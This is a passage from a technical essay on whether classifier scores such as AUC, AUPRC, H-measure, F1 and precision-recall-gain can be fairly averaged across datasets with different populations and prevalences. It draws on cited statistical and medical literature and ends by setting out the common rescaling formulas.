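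A mean AUC can also be read as the probability that the model correctly orders a random positive and a random negative from a randomly chosen dataset, but few users need to order such pairs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) point out in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* that patients seldom arrive in pairs with one of the two known to be sick. AUC has the same end points on every dataset, but, as with MMLU's shared baseline, this doesn't show that the steps between them are equal.

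### The population behind the score

Suppose a model predicts a disease from one blood marker. The marker follows a normal distribution among the sick and another among the healthy, with the same standard deviation. Write d for the gap between the two means, measured in standard deviations. The difference between a random sick patient's marker and a random healthy patient's marker is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

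AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive this formula and test how well it holds when the assumptions fail.

The best a model can do with only this marker is rank patients by it, which gives an AUC of 0.76 where d = 1 and 0.64 where d = 0.5. An AUC of 0.64 could therefore come from a model that uses weak information as well as possible or one that uses strong information poorly.

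AUC also depends on how much the marker varies in the population. Austin and Steyerberg show that d equals βσ, where σ is the marker's standard deviation within each group and β is the rise in the log-odds of disease per unit of the marker. For example, a model might use only age to predict a disease whose odds rise by about 6% per year of age (β = 0.06). If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the AUC is 0.74. At a clinic for pensioners, where the standard deviation is 5 years, it is 0.58. The model and the effect of age are the same in both populations, but the pensioners are closer in age and so harder to rank.

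The formula closely matched the actual AUCs in real patients. Austin and Steyerberg predicted deaths within 30 days among 9,298 heart attack patients admitted to Ontario hospitals. A model using age alone had an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760 from the means and variances of the two groups. A model with more than 30 variables had an AUC of 0.853, and the formula gave 0.849. In simulations the formula was less accurate at AUCs above 0.8 to 0.9 and for very skewed variables.

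A hard population changes the gaps between models' AUCs as well as lowering the AUCs themselves, so its effect doesn't cancel when we compare two averages. For example, suppose one model reads the marker so noisily that it halves the separation d in every population. It trails the best possible model by 12 points where d = 1 (0.64 against 0.76) but by 7 points where d = 0.5 (0.57 against 0.64).

The same gain in AUC also takes a larger increase in d when the AUC is already high. Raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.55 takes an increase in d of about 0.18, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 0.51.

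We can see the same thing by adding the same new marker to two models on different datasets. Two markers that are uncorrelated within each group have a combined separation of √(d₁² + d₂²). Adding a marker with d = 0.5 to a model that already has d = 0.5 raises its AUC from 0.64 to 0.69, while adding it to a model with d = 2 raises the AUC only from 0.921 to 0.928. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* reports that, in simulations of 1,040 scenarios, a new risk factor improved accuracy less when the original model was already accurate, and most when the factor was uncorrelated with those already in the model.

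Converting each AUC to d before averaging doesn't settle how much a gain on one dataset should count relative to a gain on another. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the same formula to convert published AUCs into the variance in risk that a model explains, which corresponds to d². Measured in d², the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is about 67 times the step from 0.50 to 0.55. The share of pairs ordered correctly (AUC), the distance between the groups (d) and the variance explained (d²) are all sensible quantities, but they weight the same gains very differently. Using d also doesn't remove the effect of the population, since a population twice as varied doubles every model's d and therefore the gaps between models.

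### Hand's incoherence argument

Hand raised a more radical objection, which is that AUC may not be a fair comparison even between two models on one dataset. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, starts from the cost of mistakes. Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, on a scale where the two add up to 1. At a given threshold, the average loss per patient is

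loss = c × (1 − π) × (share of negatives flagged) + (1 − c) × π × (share of positives missed)

A user who knows c can choose the threshold with the smallest loss. If the model's scores are accurate probabilities, that threshold is c. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1 and the user should flag anyone with more than a 10% chance of being sick.

Usually nobody knows c when the model is being tested. The natural solution is to take the smallest loss for each value of c and average these losses, giving more weight to the more plausible values. Hand proved that if the weights follow the distribution of the model's own scores, then

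expected minimum loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

Ranking models by AUC amounts to ranking them by expected loss with different assumptions about costs for each model. If a model's scores cluster around 0.1, AUC measures its loss mostly in situations where a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and if they cluster around 0.5, mostly where the two are equally bad. But the harm of missing a tumour doesn't depend on which model missed it. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

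Hand's alternative, the H-measure, applies one set of weights to every model:

H = 1 − L / L_max

Here L is the model's expected minimum loss and L_max is the loss of a model that can't separate the classes. An H of 0.3 means that the model's loss is 30% lower than L_max. Hand's default weights come from the Beta(2,2) distribution, 6c(1 − c), which peaks where the two mistakes are equally serious and falls to zero at the extremes. Hand admits that this choice is arbitrary and asks researchers who know more about how serious each mistake is to report a second H based on that knowledge.

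The default caused trouble for users whose data had rare positives, including two with prevalences of 2.4% and 0.032%. If positives are that rare and the two mistakes are about equally serious, a model that labels every case negative loses very little. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore proposed Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at c = π. At a prevalence of 2%, this peak corresponds to treating a miss as 49 times as serious as a false alarm.

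Hand's incoherence argument is mathematically correct, but his examples don't show that the incoherence often changes a decision. His real example compares two models that predict whether bank customers are good or bad risks. One uses age, dependants and phone ownership, and has an AUC of 0.567 and an H of 0.038. The other uses housing and debt payments, and has an AUC of 0.591 and an H of 0.035. AUC and H disagree about which is better, but both models are close to useless and the difference in H is tiny. Hand's artificial examples show the mechanism more clearly. Two ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75, but the implied weights put about 70% on equal costs for one curve and nothing on equal costs for the other. Their H values are still almost the same, at 0.293 and 0.288.

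### The reply, and what it means for averages

Hand's result depends on the user always choosing the best threshold for the costs. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, consider this assumption too optimistic. Many users don't know how to find the best threshold, and the best one on the tuning data may not be the best on new data.

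They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen test example, which amounts to flagging a random share of the patients. They draw the cost c separately, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With costs scaled so that the loss is comparable to an error rate, this gives

expected loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2

Only the loss changes from model to model in this set-up, so AUC is a coherent measure of the performance of a user who picks thresholds in this way.

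Hand and Anagnostopoulos accepted in 2021 that the derivation is correct, but doubted that such users exist. If the threshold doesn't depend on the cost, one fixed threshold is best and there is no reason to pick it at random. Picking the share of patients to flag at random also makes 1% as likely as 90%. Their example is Stoneman syndrome, which affects about one person in two million, so nobody would investigate 90% of the population for it.

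They had already described a situation that comes closer, in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure* (2013). A fraud team that has the staff to check only a certain share of transactions will use a different threshold for each model. AUC is coherent there if the share is not yet known and all shares are equally likely, which means the team must think it as likely to check nearly everything as nearly nothing. Few teams are in that position, so the reply shows that AUC can be coherent, but not that it describes most users well.

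The dispute was about comparing models on one dataset, but the formulas also give the value of a point of AUC on different datasets. In both of them, 1 − AUC is multiplied by a factor that depends on prevalence. With the formula from Flach and colleagues, raising the AUC by one point reduces the expected loss as follows:

| Prevalence | Fall in expected loss per point of AUC |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0050 |
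| 20% | 0.0032 |
| 10% | 0.0018 |
| 1% | 0.0002 |

AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, but a point of AUC is worth about 25 times as much to the user on a balanced dataset as on one where 1% of the examples are positive.

Flach and colleagues also give a version in which a point of AUC has the same value on every dataset. They treat all values of a quantity they call skew as equally likely, rather than all costs. Skew is the positives' share of the total potential loss, which is the prevalence times the cost of a miss, divided by the sum of that product and the proportion of negatives times the cost of a false alarm. The expected loss is then (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, so raising AUC by one point always lowers the expected loss by half a point.

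This is the best argument for averaging AUCs, but it requires the strong assumption that misses become more serious, relative to false alarms, as positives become rarer. At the middle of the range, where the positives and the negatives account for equal shares of the potential loss, a miss is as serious as a false alarm if half the examples are positive, and 99 times as serious if 1% are. Misses often are more serious when positives are rare, as with fraud, but missing a case of a disease isn't more harmful just because fewer people have the disease.

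Averaging H instead would not solve the problem. H applies the same weights to every model on a dataset, but it measures loss relative to L_max, which differs between datasets. With the Beta(2,2) weights, L_max is about 0.156 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.005 at 1%, so a point of H represents about 31 times as much loss on the first dataset as on the second. Hand and Anagnostopoulos also expect different problems to need different cost distributions. Flach and colleagues object to the dependence on prevalence as well, and see no stronger reason for a Beta(2,2) distribution than for a uniform one.

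### Averaging AUCs and pooling scores

Researchers with several datasets can compute an AUC on each and average the values, or pool all the examples and compute one AUC. The two results can differ widely.

| | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

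The model ranks every positive above every negative within each dataset, so its mean AUC is 1. The pooled data contain 4 × 4 = 16 positive-negative pairs. The model ranks 12 of them correctly, and the four it misranks each consist of a positive from dataset 2 and a negative from dataset 1.

Pooling can also raise AUC. Suppose two hospitals each test 100 patients, of whom 90 are sick at the first and 10 at the second. A model gives everyone at the first hospital a score of 0.9 and everyone at the second a score of 0.1. It can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital, so its AUC is 0.5 at each. Its pooled AUC is 0.90, because which hospital a patient attends strongly predicts whether they are sick.

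The pooled AUC is a weighted average of comparisons within and between datasets. With ten datasets of the same size and prevalence, 90% of the positive-negative pairs are between datasets. The pooled AUC therefore mainly measures whether scores mean the same thing across datasets, which the mean AUC doesn't measure.

The mean of the separate AUCs is closer to what matters if each hospital can choose its own threshold, while the pooled AUC is more relevant if a company must apply one threshold to everybody. In the table, a threshold of 0.5 would flag everyone in dataset 1 and nobody in dataset 2, even though the mean AUC is perfect.

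The same choice arises within one dataset when researchers use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, ten parts, called folds, and train ten models, each on nine folds, to score the remaining one. Pooling the scores compares scores from different models, so a model that gives slightly higher scores overall can distort the pooled ranking even if each model orders its own fold well. Averaging the ten AUCs avoids this, but a small fold gives a crude estimate. A fold with 2 positives and 8 negatives has only 16 pairs, so one pair in the wrong order lowers its AUC by about 6 points, and a fold without positives has no AUC.

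*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of scores that mean different things in different groups. The scores were predictions of death in hospital for patients in the public part of eICU, an intensive-care database. AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. But the predicted probabilities were badly off for African American patients and almost exactly right for Caucasian patients, and at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The sample was too small to generalise from, as Flores and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows that a group's AUC can be better while decisions based on the scores are worse.

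### Two detectors with the same mean

A mean AUC can also hide near-chance performance on one dataset. Suppose two detectors of AI-written text are each tested on the output of five language models. The first has an AUC of 0.99 on four of them and 0.54 on the fifth, while the second has 0.90 on all five. Both have a mean AUC of 0.90.

People who use such a detector want very few false accusations, so suppose they set the threshold on each dataset to flag 1% of human writing. If the scores are normal with equal spread, the first detector catches 83% of the AI-written text from each of the first four models and about 1% from the fifth, while the second catches 30% from every model. The first detector would be worthless to a school whose students all use the fifth model. On an even mixture of the five models, the first detector would catch 67% and the second 30%.

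Averaging AUC across datasets hides the spread between them, and each AUC hides how the detector performs at the threshold in use. Hand and colleagues make the second point about AUC and H. Both average over many thresholds, so their ranking of models can differ from the ranking at the threshold a user adopts.

### How medicine combines AUCs

Medical researchers have a more careful way to combine AUCs, which they usually call c-statistics. They often test one prediction model on patients from many hospitals or general practices and need a summary that also shows how much the results vary. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* and test which scale suits it.

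The first step is to replace each c-statistic C with its logit, log(C / (1 − C)), which stretches the scale near 1. The second is to fit a random-effects model, in which each site has its own true value:

- the estimate at site i is normal around the true value μᵢ, with sampling variance Sᵢ²
- the true values are normal around an overall mean μ, with variance τ²

Each site's weight is 1 / (Sᵢ² + τ²). When AUC varies little between sites, large sites get most of the weight. When it varies a lot, τ² is the larger term and the weights are nearly equal, much as in a macro-average.

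The third step is to compute a prediction interval, the range in which the c-statistic at a new, similar site would probably fall. With k sites, it is

μ ± t × √(τ² + the squared standard error of μ)

where μ and τ² are estimates and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. The researchers then convert both ends back to the original scale. A confidence interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, and it can be narrow even when the sites are very different.

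Snell and colleagues chose the logit scale after simulating 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each, under 63 combinations of conditions. The model predicted deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, from age. When the effect of age varied between studies, the raw c-statistics were often skewed, especially around 0.9, where a study can be far below the average but only slightly above it. The logits were closest to normally distributed, although some skew remained when age had a strong or very variable effect.

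They then applied the method to QRISK2, which British doctors use to estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk, in 25 general practices. The average AUC was almost the same on both scales, at about 0.83. The 95% prediction interval was 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale and 0.69 to 0.97 on the raw scale. About 90% of the variation between practices reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Without the four practices that had few cases, the interval was 0.67 to 0.91 on the logit scale and 0.70 to 0.94 on the raw scale.

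A doctor who reads only the average would expect the model to order 83% of pairs correctly, but at the next practice the figure might be anywhere from 67% to 92%. The interval doesn't show why practices differ. QRISK2 may suit some populations badly, or the patients at some practices may be more alike, as in the pensioners' clinic.

Other reviews use the same approach. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, the protocol for a study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, specifies random effects because performance may differ with the mix of patients. *Prediction of incident atrial fibrillation in community-based electronic health records* treats the evidence that a model can tell patients apart as insufficient if the interval includes 0.5, however high the average is.

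Practice varies, though. *Early predictive value of prediction models for mortality after transcatheter aortic valve replacement*, a review of models for heart-valve patients, uses logits only if the average is above 80% or below 20%, so results averaging 79% and 81% would be pooled differently. *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk among people living with HIV* pools logits but then grades the results in fixed bands, such as "acceptable" for 0.70 to 0.79. If the best available marker has d = 0.5, even the best possible model has an AUC of 0.64 and is graded "moderate".

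Averaging logits instead of AUCs changes how much a gain on one dataset counts against a loss on another. On the logit scale, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is 3.7 times the step from 0.50 to 0.55. Suppose model A has AUCs of 0.95 and 0.60 on two datasets and model B has 0.88 and 0.68. B has the higher plain mean, 0.780 against 0.775, but averaging the logits and converting back gives A 0.84 and B 0.80. Snell and colleagues chose logits because they fit a normal distribution better, which is a good reason when the aim is to predict how one model will do at a new site. But a better fit doesn't establish whether A's seven-point lead on the first dataset is worth more than B's eight-point lead on the second.

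## Precision-recall scores across datasets

AUPRC is the clearest case of a score whose scale shifts between datasets, because its end points, unlike those of AUC, are not the same on every dataset. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, drew scores for 100 positives and 100 negatives from two normal distributions, then repeated every negative 99 times so that prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. The AUC was 0.866 both times, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

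Precision causes the fall. At any threshold,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Only precision mixes the two classes, so it changes with prevalence while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

For a random ranking, recall equals the false positive rate and the formula gives π, the same chance level as in the clinic example. (Average precision runs slightly higher in small samples. With one positive and one negative, the two possible rankings score 1 and 0.5, so guessing averages 0.75.)

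### The minimum precision-recall curve

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that even the worst possible ranking has a positive area under the precision-recall curve. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, a model that flags 20 positives and 80 negatives has a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.2. It can't have a recall of 0.6 at the same precision, because it would have to flag 60 positives and 240 negatives, and there are only 200 negatives.

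In general, a dataset of n examples has πn positives and (1 − π)n negatives. At recall r the model has flagged rπn positives, and it can't have flagged more than all the negatives, so

precision ≥ rπn / (rπn + (1 − π)n) = πr / (1 − π + πr)

The worst ranking, which puts every negative above every positive, sits exactly on this bound at every recall. The area under the bound is therefore the minimum AUPRC. To find it, write the fraction as 1 − (1 − π)/(1 − π + πr) and integrate over r from 0 to 1:

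minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

| Prevalence | Worst ranking | Random ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |

### What the shift does to an average

Boyd and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts facts in a film database, such as a film's genre or a person's gender. Each kind of fact, or predicate, is a separate dataset. Prevalence is near 50% for gender and near 5% for genre, so an AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than guessing on gender and fairly good on genre, but an average treats the two scores as equal.

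Their remedy is the normalised area, AUCNPR:

AUCNPR = (AUPRC − minimum AUPRC) / (1 − minimum AUPRC)

The worst ranking now scores 0 and the best scores 1 on every dataset, and models keep their order within each dataset. On the film database, the program's mean over six predicates fell from 0.733 to 0.680. Three predicates scored 1 both before and after. Gender fell from 0.509 to 0.325, the "movie" predicate from 0.267 to 0.141, and genre from 0.624 to 0.611. The two figures for "movie" imply a prevalence of about 27%, so the program was roughly at chance on that predicate. It was also roughly at chance on gender, and neither mean shows this.

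Boyd and colleagues regard an equal range as necessary but not sufficient for comparing datasets. They note that an AUCNPR of 0.4 on gender and an AUCNPR of 0.4 on genre would still not be fully comparable. One reason is that the chance level still depends on prevalence. Guessing has an AUCNPR of about 0.28 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.03 at 5%.

Subtracting the chance level instead gives (AUPRC − π) / (1 − π), which is 0 for random guessing on every dataset. Boyd and colleagues rejected this because the lowest possible score would vary between datasets and could be negative. The adjusted score also still depends on prevalence. Baygin and colleagues' results on two test sets that differ only in the number of negatives give an adjusted score of 0.77 at 50% prevalence and 0.35 at 1%. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which compares US states with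 different collision rates, nevertheless reports this score beside raw average precision and calls it prevalence-neutral.

When we compare two models' averages, shifts in the chance level cancel because both models share them, but differences in the value of a gain don't. For example, the screening model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If an improved version halves the false positive rate, its AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.875 at every prevalence, but the rise in its average precision varies widely with prevalence.

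| Prevalence | Average precision before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.811 | 0.853 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.573 | 0.680 | 0.107 |
| 2% | 0.116 | 0.201 | 0.085 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

The same improvement counts about 17 times as much on a dataset with 20% positives as on one with 0.1%. AUCNPR can't correct for this, because it multiplies each gap between models by 1 / (1 − minimum AUPRC), which is at most 1.44 when positives are the minority.

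Whether to adjust average precision for prevalence depends on how the model will be used. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 98% of the improved model's alerts are still false, so someone who has to read them gains little, and a small gain in average precision reflects that fairly well.

### Changing the ratio of negatives

Researchers often discard negatives to make a dataset easier to work with, which changes the scale of precision-recall scores. Boyd and colleagues trained models to predict who advises whom in a university department, using training sets with 1 to 24 negatives per positive. They tested each model on a test set with the same ratio as its training set and on the original test set, which had 24 negatives per positive. The model trained at 1:1 had an AUPRC of 0.851 on the 1:1 test set and 0.330 on the original. Its AUCNPR scores were only slightly closer, at 0.785 and 0.316.

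The model trained on the original ratio scored 0.363 on the original test set, the highest of the seven models. That was also the lowest score in the column of matched test sets, so someone reading only that column would have ranked the best model last. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, likewise warns that balanced test sets may lead to wrong conclusions when real connections are rare.

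The sensitivity to prevalence has one convenient side, which is that anybody can calculate it. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, showed that the formula for precision predicts how a whole curve moves when the ratio changes. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, use the same relation to restate every precision at one reference prevalence π₀:

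calibrated precision = recall / (recall + false positive rate × (1 − π₀)/π₀)

On a credit card dataset in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, this gave nearly the same areas as averaging over many test sets with negatives removed at random.

But the choice of reference prevalence, π₀, can change which model wins. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of four datasets with under 1% positives. With π₀ at 50%, the rankings by calibrated area agreed more with those by AUC than with those by ordinary AUPRC. They therefore advise setting π₀ close to the real prevalence. That works well for tracking one fraud detector from month to month, but no single π₀ is close to the real prevalence of both a balanced dataset and one with 0.1% positives.

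The difficulty that AUC had also remains under a common π₀. The calibrated area then depends only on the ROC curve, so the gaps between models still widen or narrow when the classes in a population are easier to tell apart.

### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015) make a different objection in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, that precision should never be averaged arithmetically. Suppose a model's precision is 50% on one dataset and 10% on another. Someone who wants one true hit from each must check 2 flagged items in the first and 10 in the second, a mean of 6. The arithmetic mean of the precisions, 30%, implies about 3.3. The harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is 16.7%, which gives the correct 6.

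They apply this to both axes of the curve, using a reciprocal scale on which the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision) = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × (false positives / true positives)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall) = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × (false negatives / true positives)

The screening model has a precision gain of 0.875 and a recall gain of 0.94 at a prevalence of 20%. At the hospital where 2% of patients are sick, its precision gain is still 0.875 and its recall gain is 0.995. Precision gain stays the same because, as Williams showed, it equals 1 − (false positive rate / recall). Recall gain still depends on prevalence. A model that flags everybody has a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 on every dataset.

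Unlike AUPRC, the area under this curve, AUPRG, determines the expected value of a rescaled F1 if the user's thresholds follow a particular uniform distribution. In the simplest case, where precision gain is 1 at the start of the curve, that expected value is AUPRG/2 + 1/4.

Flach and Kull tested whether the change matters by ranking 30 randomly chosen models on each of 886 tasks from OpenML, a public repository. AUPRC and AUPRG disagreed about the best model in 24% of tasks and about the top three in 58%. AUPRC and AUC disagreed at similar rates, 29% and 65%. The choice of area therefore often changes which models rank highest, but these results favour AUPRG only for people who care about F1 over the range of thresholds that the theorem assumes.

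The claim that arithmetic averages of precision are always wrong is also too strong. If a reader checks ten flagged items from each of two datasets and finds 5 true hits in one and 1 in the other, the precisions are 50% and 10%, and their arithmetic mean of 30% exactly matches the overall rate of 6 out of 20. The arithmetic mean suits someone who has a fixed amount of time for each dataset, while the harmonic mean suits someone who needs a fixed number of hits from each.

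AUPRG also works poorly when positives are very rare, because precision gain and recall gain are both compressed near 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precisions of 10% and 50% become precision gains of 0.991 and 0.999. Siblini and colleagues consider the area hardly usable in such cases.

*SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict where species live, uses the area under the precision-recall-gain curve (AUPRG) because some species are much rarer in the data than others. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 86.9% and the best neural network 85.4%, although the two were nearly tied on AUC. The benchmark reports the median AUPRG over species instead of the mean, so a few species with very low scores can't dominate the result. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, includes its own implementation of AUPRG because nobody had maintained the original code for years.

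### Averaging F1

F1 depends on prevalence because precision does. The screening model has an F1 of 0.73 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.24 at 2%. Flagging everybody at prevalence π gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 on a balanced dataset and 0.10 at a prevalence of 5%. F1 also depends on which class the researchers call positive. In one table from Baygin and colleagues, swapping the positive and negative classes raises F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 without changing any predictions.

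Flach and Kull recommend converting each F1 to an F-gain, averaging the gains and converting back at the end:

F-gain = (F1 − π) / ((1 − π) × F1) = 1 − [π/(1 − π)] × (false positives + false negatives) / (2 × true positives)

They make this recommendation partly for cross-validation, where averaging F1 over folds is common. When all the folds have the same prevalence, their method is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the F1 scores. A model with F1 scores of 0.9 and 0.1 on two folds then gets 0.18 and ranks below a model with 0.45 on both, though the plain mean ranks it higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. On its bad fold the first model makes 18 mistakes for every true positive, which is hard to see from the plain mean.

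The method works less well across datasets with different prevalences. The factor π/(1 − π) is 1 on a balanced dataset and 1/99 at a prevalence of 1%, so one extra mistake per true positive lowers F-gain 99 times as much on the balanced dataset. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure improvement over flagging everybody, which is a far worse strategy when positives are rare. It makes less sense if mistakes are equally harmful in every dataset.

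Boyd and colleagues asked whether a corrected F1 could take account of the minimum curve, and proved that it can't meet three simple requirements at once:

- It is 0 everywhere on the minimum curve.
- It rises when recall rises and precision stays the same.
- It rises when precision rises and recall stays the same.

The point with recall and precision of 0 is on the minimum curve, so it scores 0. Raising precision to π must raise the score, and raising recall to 1 must raise it again. But flagging everybody gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, and that point is also on the minimum curve, so it must score 0.

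If the score is allowed to stay level instead of rising, a solution exists, but it gives 0 to every model with a precision of π or less. Boyd and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because it ignores distinctions among models that are worse than guessing, though most users would lose little by that. F-gain avoids the contradiction by dropping the first requirement, so flagging everybody gets an F-gain of 0.5.

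### AUPRC or AUC when positives are rare

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUC on imbalanced data, and Siblini and colleagues give the usual reason. The false positive rate divides false alarms by the number of negatives, so when negatives are plentiful, a model can raise a great many false alarms and still have a low rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are hits, which is closer to what a fraud investigator experiences.

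McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that AUPRC is the better metric for such data. They set the threshold at each positive's score in turn and average over the positives:

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share of all examples flagged)

Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where the model has flagged few examples. Suppose ten examples include two positives, which the model ranks second and last. Swapping the first two examples raises average precision from 0.35 to 0.60, while swapping the last two raises it only to 0.36. Each swap raises AUC by 0.0625.

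McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on the use and not on imbalance. AUPRC suits a laboratory that can afford to test only the most promising molecules. AUC suits comparisons with no particular use in mind, and cancer screening, where the worst mistakes are sick patients with low scores. (AUC's own assumptions about costs, which Hand criticised, still apply.)

They also proved that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are common. In a dataset with two groups, if the model's probabilities are accurate for the group with fewer positives and those positives are rare enough, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly be within the other group. In simulations where the groups had prevalences of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to a ranking. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking of the 5% group and worsened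 that of the 1% group, while choosing by AUC improved both.

The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four public datasets and compared groups by sex and by race. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group more as the difference in prevalence grew (rank correlation 0.905), but this correlation is based on eight comparisons, and the theorem assumes accurate probabilities.

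The result concerns groups within one dataset. If AUPRC is computed separately for each group and then averaged, the groups are no longer ranked against each other, but an improvement can still count for more in one group than in another, as in the table of gains above. The gain isn't always larger in the group with more positives, since the screening model gained more at 20% than at 50%.

McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC was better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most frequently cited source recommends looking at precision-recall curves, which is different from recommending the area under them.

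Later papers have not settled the matter. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early oesophageal cancer, accepts that neither metric is preferable everywhere. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still recommends precision-recall curves for skewed data, and *VAE-Inf* (2026) prefers AUPRC because a large improvement on the rare class may barely move AUC. That is true of improvements at the top of the ranking, but in the screening example at 0.1% prevalence, AUC moved four times as much as average precision.

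McDermott and colleagues regard the size of a score as irrelevant to choosing between models, because only the order of the scores matters. This is right for a single dataset, but when researchers average over datasets, the size of each difference helps determine which model has the higher average.

On a single dataset, AUC and precision-recall scores can rank two models differently only if the models' curves cross. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the theorem behind this in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*. According to the theorem, if both models make the best use of the scores they assign, one model's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's everywhere exactly when its precision-recall curve is too. A model whose curves are higher on every dataset therefore has the better average on both metrics.

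Pooling can hide that one forecast does better at every location. Researchers who evaluate weather forecasts often add up hits and false alarms over many places and draw one curve. In an example from Pic and colleagues, forecast A has the higher curve at both of two locations, but the pooled curves cross because forecast B's values are more spread out at one location. Averaging the areas under each forecast's two separate curves would have kept A ahead. Adding counts also assumes that an event, such as a hot day, means the same thing everywhere.

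### When averaging AUPRC is defensible

The case for averaging these scores is strongest in search. A test collection has many queries, each with its own relevant documents, and a query's average precision is the mean of the precision at each relevant document in the ranked list. If a reader picks a random query and a random relevant document for it, then reads down the list to that document, the mean average precision over queries is the expected share of relevant documents among those read. Average precision differs between queries partly because some have few relevant documents, but those queries do take readers more effort.

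This defence requires test sets with the same prevalence as the real task. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) shows how badly an average can transfer when the prevalences differ. A detector had a precision of 1.00 on a pool in which every example was positive and 0.91 on a pool with 82% prevalence, for a mean of 0.955. On a third pool, with 10.5% prevalence, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the precision formula predicted from that pool's prevalence. The 1.00 gave no information about the detector, because precision is always 1 when there are no negatives.

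Averaging AUPRC is also reasonable when all the datasets have about the same prevalence, such as when one hospital group tests a model at similar sites. The worst and random scores are then about the same everywhere, and any remaining doubt about whether the scores share a unit applies to AUC too. If prevalences differ and nobody will work down the model's ranked list from the top, the mean AUPRC weights the datasets unequally, depending on how many negatives each one happens to contain.

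## Rescaling scores before averaging

If a point on one dataset is worth more than a point on another, the natural remedy is to convert both to a common unit before averaging. Most formulas for doing this have the same form:

rescaled score = (score − offset) / divisor

Rescaling subtracts an offset from each score and divides the result by a divisor, and both differ between datasets. The offset cancels when we compare two models' averages, so only the divisor can change the ranking. Choosing a rescaling formula therefore sets each dataset's weight in the ranking, which is one over its divisor.

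| Formula | Offset | Divisor | What the unit depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correction | Score of guessing | Perfect score minus score of guessing | The definition of guessing |
| Baseline-relative improvement | Baseline model's score | Baseline model's score | The baseline |
| Human normalisation | Score of random play | Human score minus random score | The humans and the test conditions |
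| Min-max scaling | Worst model's score | Best score minus worst score | The models in the comparison |
| z-score | Mean over the models | Standard deviation over the models | The models in the comparison |

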